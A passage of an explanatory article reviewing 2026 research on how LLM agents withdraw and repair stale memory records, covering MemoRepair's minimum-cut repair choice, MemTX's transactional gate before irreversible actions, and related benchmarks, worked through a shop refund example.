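1. Starting from the invalid record, follow the dependency edges and withdraw every descendant at once, before any repair begins.
2. Work out how to replace each descendant. A program can recalculate a number, and a language model can rewrite a summary from the evidence that remains. Some records have no adequate evidence left and stay withdrawn.
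3. Choose which replacements are worth making, and build them in order, so that each one uses only sound or already repaired records.
4. Validate each replacement and republish it only if it passes and everything it needs has passed too.

Withdrawing everything first makes some sound records temporarily unavailable, but it prevents the agent from using invalid records during the repair.

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems on two public collections of agent tasks. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool, the six systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected records usable, while MemoRepair left none. But if the edges are complete, MemoRepair's result follows from its first step and isn't an empirical discovery.

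The share of descendants restored is a better test. After corrections, Zhao and colleagues republished 45 percent of the repairable descendants in one collection and 33 percent in the other. After deletions, the figures were 22 and 5 percent, because many descendants couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. A shop that used this procedure would avoid acting on outdated records but could lose much of its memory.

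Validation also needs more than one kind of check. A format test alone accepted 88.6 percent of the stale replacements and a task performance test alone accepted 29.8 percent, while the full set of checks accepted none.

A model trained on the withdrawn records can also be among the things derived from them. In the test, withdrawing the records from the store barely changed what the model had learned, and retraining the model to suppress them left stale copies in the store. Both problems went away only when the researchers withdrew the records and retrained the model.

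### Choosing repairs with a minimum cut

Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, and some records are useful only if others come back as well. For each record i, MemoRepair uses a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. It picks the set of repairs with the largest total of

wᵢ − λcᵢ

where λ is a number that determines how heavily costs count. It may not repair a record without also repairing the withdrawn records that the replacement needs.

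Suppose the till record has replaced 17 May with 11 May, and four records depended on the old date. The values below are invented, and λ is 1.

| Record | Value | Cost | Net | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility decision | 1 | 4 | −3 | Nothing else |
| Customer summary | 6 | 1 | +5 | Decision |
| Rule about faded receipts | 1 | 5 | −4 | Nothing else |
| Risk score | 3 | 1 | +2 | Decision and rule |

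The decision isn't worth repairing by itself, but the summary can't be restored without it. Repairing both has a net value of 5 − 3 = 2. Adding the risk score would also require repairing the rule, which would reduce the total to 0. The best choice is to repair the decision and the summary and leave the other two records withdrawn.

The same choice can be drawn as a network of pipes between a source and a sink:

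- A pipe runs from the source to each record with a positive net value. Its capacity is that value, so the summary gets 5 and the risk score gets 2.
- A pipe runs from each record with a negative net value to the sink. Its capacity is the size of the loss, so the decision gets 3 and the rule gets 4.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each record to every record it needs.

A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink, and its capacity is the sum of theirs. Records still connected to the source after the cut need repair. The unlimited pipes prevent a cut from leaving the summary on the source's side and the decision on the other.

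Repairing nothing cuts the pipes with capacities 5 and 2, for a total of 7. Repairing everything cuts the pipes with capacities 3 and 4, also for a total of 7. Repairing only the decision and the summary cuts the decision's pipe of 3 and the risk score's pipe of 2, for a total of 5. No cut has a smaller total, because a flow of 5 can pass through the network: 3 from the summary through the decision, and 2 from the risk score through the rule. The net value of repairing the decision and the summary is the sum of the positive values minus the cut, or 7 − 5 = 2.

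If λ falls to 0.5, the four net values become −1, 5.5, −1.5 and 2.5, and repairing everything is best. A person could compare all 16 subsets of four records, but a withdrawal that reaches 40 records leaves about a trillion subsets to compare. Standard minimum-cut programs find the best subset without listing them all.

On the two task collections, this method recovered at least 91 percent of what exhaustive repair recovered, at 57 to 76 percent of the cost. A designer has to supply the values and costs, and the method cannot ensure that they are sensible.

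### Staged beliefs and a gate before actions

MemoRepair begins once a record has proved invalid. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that also tries to stop bad records from causing irreversible actions. Its running example is a support agent that decides whether an order is eligible for a refund.

MemTX borrows the transaction from databases, a group of changes that a program prepares privately before making them official. An agent's new belief starts as a draft. When the agent asks to commit it, the system makes four checks:

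1. Evidence: the stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source is highly trusted.
2. Validity: the belief must apply at the current time.
3. Conflict: if a rival value was committed after the agent began its work, the draft fails as outdated. Otherwise, the more authoritative source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
4. Dependencies: nothing that the belief rests on may be awaiting withdrawal.

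Before an irreversible action, a gate checks for unfinished drafts and blocks the action if it finds any that the agent's transaction did not already account for. A stricter setting also requires at least one belief approved as safe to act on.

These rules would not have stopped the refund in the example. The reading of 17 May has confidence 0.92, above 0.6, and no rival date was on record on 12 June. The system would commit the date and then "eligible", which would open the gate. The gate doesn't account for the 200 that a wrong payment costs, and the approved belief in the stricter setting can be about something unrelated. A shop would still need the expected-loss calculation.

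When a committed belief later fails, MemTX follows its edges and handles each descendant by type. It revokes beliefs, sets summaries and copies aside for rebuilding, marks reversible actions for compensation, and records irreversible actions as effects that have escaped.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases. Sixty contained a trap, and in the other 30 the agent should just do its job, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. A harder set of 56 cases combined several faults. The researchers compared MemTX with their own rebuilds of five published designs, and with versions of three of those designs that had one MemTX feature added.

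| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 cases: MemTX | 56 cases: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 74 | 49 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73 | 61 | 29 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 85 | 75 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 73 | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 70 | 52 | 43 |

The case counts here are calculated from the published success rates. With GPT-5.5, MemTX succeeded on two fewer cases than an older transaction system to which the researchers had added cascading retraction, which is a statistical tie. On the harder cases, MemTX was clearly ahead with the same model. In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX completed all 24 without acting on a wrong value, while the older system, its closest rival, completed 12 and did harm in 6.

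These runs did not use the gate's stricter setting. Removing the cascading retraction lowered the score on the 90 cases by about 11 percentage points, roughly as much as removing the conflict check did. Removing the treatment by type did not change the scores, but it removed the record of which actions needed compensation.

### Copying without naming the source

Every system failed one group of the harder cases, regardless of the model used. In these cases, an agent read private information, wrote it into a shared summary, and then acted on the summary. MemTX blocks such a summary if the agent declares where the content came from. GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring its source, so MemTX had no recorded link between the two to check.

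Unrecorded dependencies are a serious weakness for retraction too. If the refund agent types "bought 17 May" into the customer's file without citing the photograph, rejecting the photograph won't change the file. The researchers verified by computer that their program repaired all recorded descendants in more than five million states of a simplified version, but that guarantee doesn't cover unrecorded ones.

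Another failure occurred when MemTX correctly rejected an outdated draft and the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction. The rival value had been committed before the new transaction began, so the draft no longer counted as late, and MemTX decided by which source had more authority. On three of the five models, such retries defeated the protection against outdated writes in every system tested. A store could prevent this by keeping the original observation time when an agent resubmits a draft.

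### Noticing a change and getting the new value right

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, avoid the problem of missing edges by having people annotate the links between memories in each test case, so the system only has to use them. It marks the outdated fact as superseded, the conclusion that rested on it as needing verification, and a decision that used the conclusion as historical. In the receipt example, these would be 17 May, "eligible" and the decision to pay, respectively.

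PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Following the links contributed little. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate step that checked the question for outdated assumptions mattered much more. Each case held only six memories, and the model received five at a time, so it could usually work out what had changed without the labels. Following links might help more in a store with thousands of records, which this test did not cover.

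Even perfect edges don't produce a correct replacement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate the two steps with a simple formula. Let m be the share of changed values that a memory fails to notice, r the share of noticed ones that it then gets right, and a the share of unnoticed ones that happen to be right anyway. The share of correct values after the change is

(1 − m)r + ma

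In a test with simulated personal records, an assistant stored items such as "my important contacts", which it derived from a calendar using the person's own definition. After the person changed the definition, a memory system that never invalidated anything gave the correct new value 7.5 percent of the time. A system that detected nearly every change and used its model to recompute the value was correct 6.7 percent of the time. Despite their similar scores, the systems need different improvements, better detection of changes in the first and better recomputation in the second.

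For example, 23.5 percent of values are correct when m = 0.1, r = 0.25 and a = 0.1. Noticing every change would raise that only to 25 percent. Raising r to 0.91 instead would raise it to 82.9 percent.

Those values of r are realistic. Four open-weight models got at most 25 percent of the changed values right when an item depended on a definition, while exact calculation got at least 91 percent. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 91.8 percent when given every relevant record in structured form. Having a model write a small program to calculate the value also closed most of the gap. The refund system should therefore use ordinary code to count the days from 11 May to 12 June and leave only the wording of the summary to a language model.

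Xu and colleagues also found that links to cited records missed 16.9 percent of changed items after ordinary revisions of the records and 32.4 percent after changes of definition, mostly because a new record had become relevant. Suppose the shop's system concludes that a customer has made fewer than three claims this year and cites her two claims. A third claim makes the conclusion false without changing either cited record. To catch this, the system needs a link to the whole list of claims, or a condition like those on Doyle's out-list.

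### Missing links and false ones

A single missing edge can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed edges at random, the share of invalid records that stayed usable rose quickly. If a record can be reached only through a chain of n edges, and each is missing with probability p, the chance of failing to reach it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A chain of 19 edges gives nearly the figures they measured:

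| Edges lost | Invalid records still usable | Expected for a chain of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The real graphs were surely more varied than one long chain, but the calculation shows why small losses matter so much when records build on one another. The chains in the Tether experiment were much shorter, and losing 5 percent of their edges led the assistant to publish 5.8 percent of the failing objects.

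False edges have the opposite effect, causing the system to withdraw conclusions that are still sound. In Tether, adding one false edge for every five real ones doubled the checks on unaffected objects, from 0.15 to 0.30 per object, and left safety unchanged.

A missing edge leads to a far larger loss for the refund. Suppose the shop hasn't paid yet when the employee finds the till record. Paying would then have an expected loss of about 162, as calculated earlier, while a further check that settled the matter would have a loss of 3. Recording a possible link between the date and the decision is worthwhile if the probability that the link is real exceeds 3/162, or about 2 percent. For the warranty reminder, a check is never worthwhile because a mistake has a loss of only 2, so the system could drop the reminder instead.

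This calculation assumes that a false edge leads to a check. It is less favorable if the system refuses the claim outright or leaves the record withdrawn, as MemoRepair often does. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which an agent learns that an audit receipt is no longer valid. Leaving the agent's plan unchanged has an expected loss of 1/4, and correcting only the parts that depend on the receipt reduces that to zero. Resetting an unrelated task as well repeats finished work half the time, for a loss of 1/8, half the loss from leaving the plan unchanged.

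StateGraph, a system described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tries to filter out false edges by asking a language model whether each conclusion would still hold if its supposed premise failed. If a strict premise fails, the system looks for other support before withdrawing the conclusion, so the bank statement could still support the conclusion "eligible". StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2 percent of sound conclusions, compared with 19.0 percent without the question about each edge and 21.0 percent without the search for other support.

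Finding the edges remained hard. StateGraph's final set scored 61.7 percent on F1, which combines precision and recall, but it had to infer links that people left unstated in conversation. Tether recorded 99.8 percent of the edges in its main test, with users pasting in documents that stated the links explicitly. Customer service records probably contain both stated and unstated links.

### Few outside tests

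Three researchers worked on all four of the Tether, MemTX, PACMI and StateGraph papers. Each team wrote the main benchmark for its own system, so the tests contain the faults that the system was designed to handle. Zhao and colleagues used public tasks but defined the invalidations and most of the measures themselves. Xu and colleagues, a separate group, tested six existing memory systems and one they had built to validate their benchmark. None of the six existing systems was designed to carry retractions.

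One outside test of MemTX gave a much weaker result. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt MemTX and ran it on cases adapted from STALE, another group's benchmark. In these cases, an event undermines a stored statement without mentioning it. For example, a traveler changes her destination, which makes an earlier train recommendation useless.

| Model | Plain static baseline | MemTX, rebuilt | TRACE |
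|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.3% | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 22.1% | 26.9% | 54.4% |

MemTX looks for conflicts between two values of the same attribute, so it can miss conflicts between different attributes, such as a destination and a train. TRACE does better because it uses a model to check whether later events undermine each stored item, but it uses more than twice as many tokens. Xiong and colleagues may have rebuilt MemTX imperfectly, and they were also promoting a rival method. Still, the result suggests that MemTX's high scores depend on conflicts and sources being explicit.

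### After the money has gone

In the refund example, the shop has paid by the time the till record turns up. At that point, 11 May has a probability of about 0.81, so the system should first show "eligible" as unsettled, as Tether would. Suppose the customer's receipt number then confirms that the till record is hers. The system can now repair the rest:

| Record | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
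| Bought 17 May | Withdraw it, but keep the report of the reading |
| Eligible | Recalculate it from 11 May, which gives 32 days and "not eligible" |
| Customer summary | Rewrite and check it before anyone uses it again |
| Rule about faded receipts | Withdraw it until verified cases support it |
| The shop paid the refund | Keep it, because it is true, and link it to a request for compensation |

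Withdrawing the conclusion that a customer was eligible for a refund doesn't bring back money already paid. Compensation is a new action that makes up for an old one, such as asking the customer to repay the refund, or writing off the loss and correcting the accounts. If the agent also emailed her that she was eligible, it can send a correction.

Of these systems, only MemTX deals with past actions. Li and colleagues say it records an obligation to compensate for them but doesn't carry it out. MemTX also classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, but a shop may be able to cancel a refund until the bank settles it. With a one-day delay before settlement, the till record could turn up while the shop could still cancel the refund.

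Asking for the money back needs its own threshold, because if the shop is wrong, it will be accusing an honest customer of claiming too late. For a cheap kettle, the shop might reasonably write off the loss even when it is certain of the date.

The shop could also be wrong a second time, for example if a cashier had attached the customer's receipt number to the wrong sale. Then 17 May would become acceptable again, and the system would have to cancel the request or return any money she had repaid. It can find that request only if it stored a dependency edge from the request to the till record.
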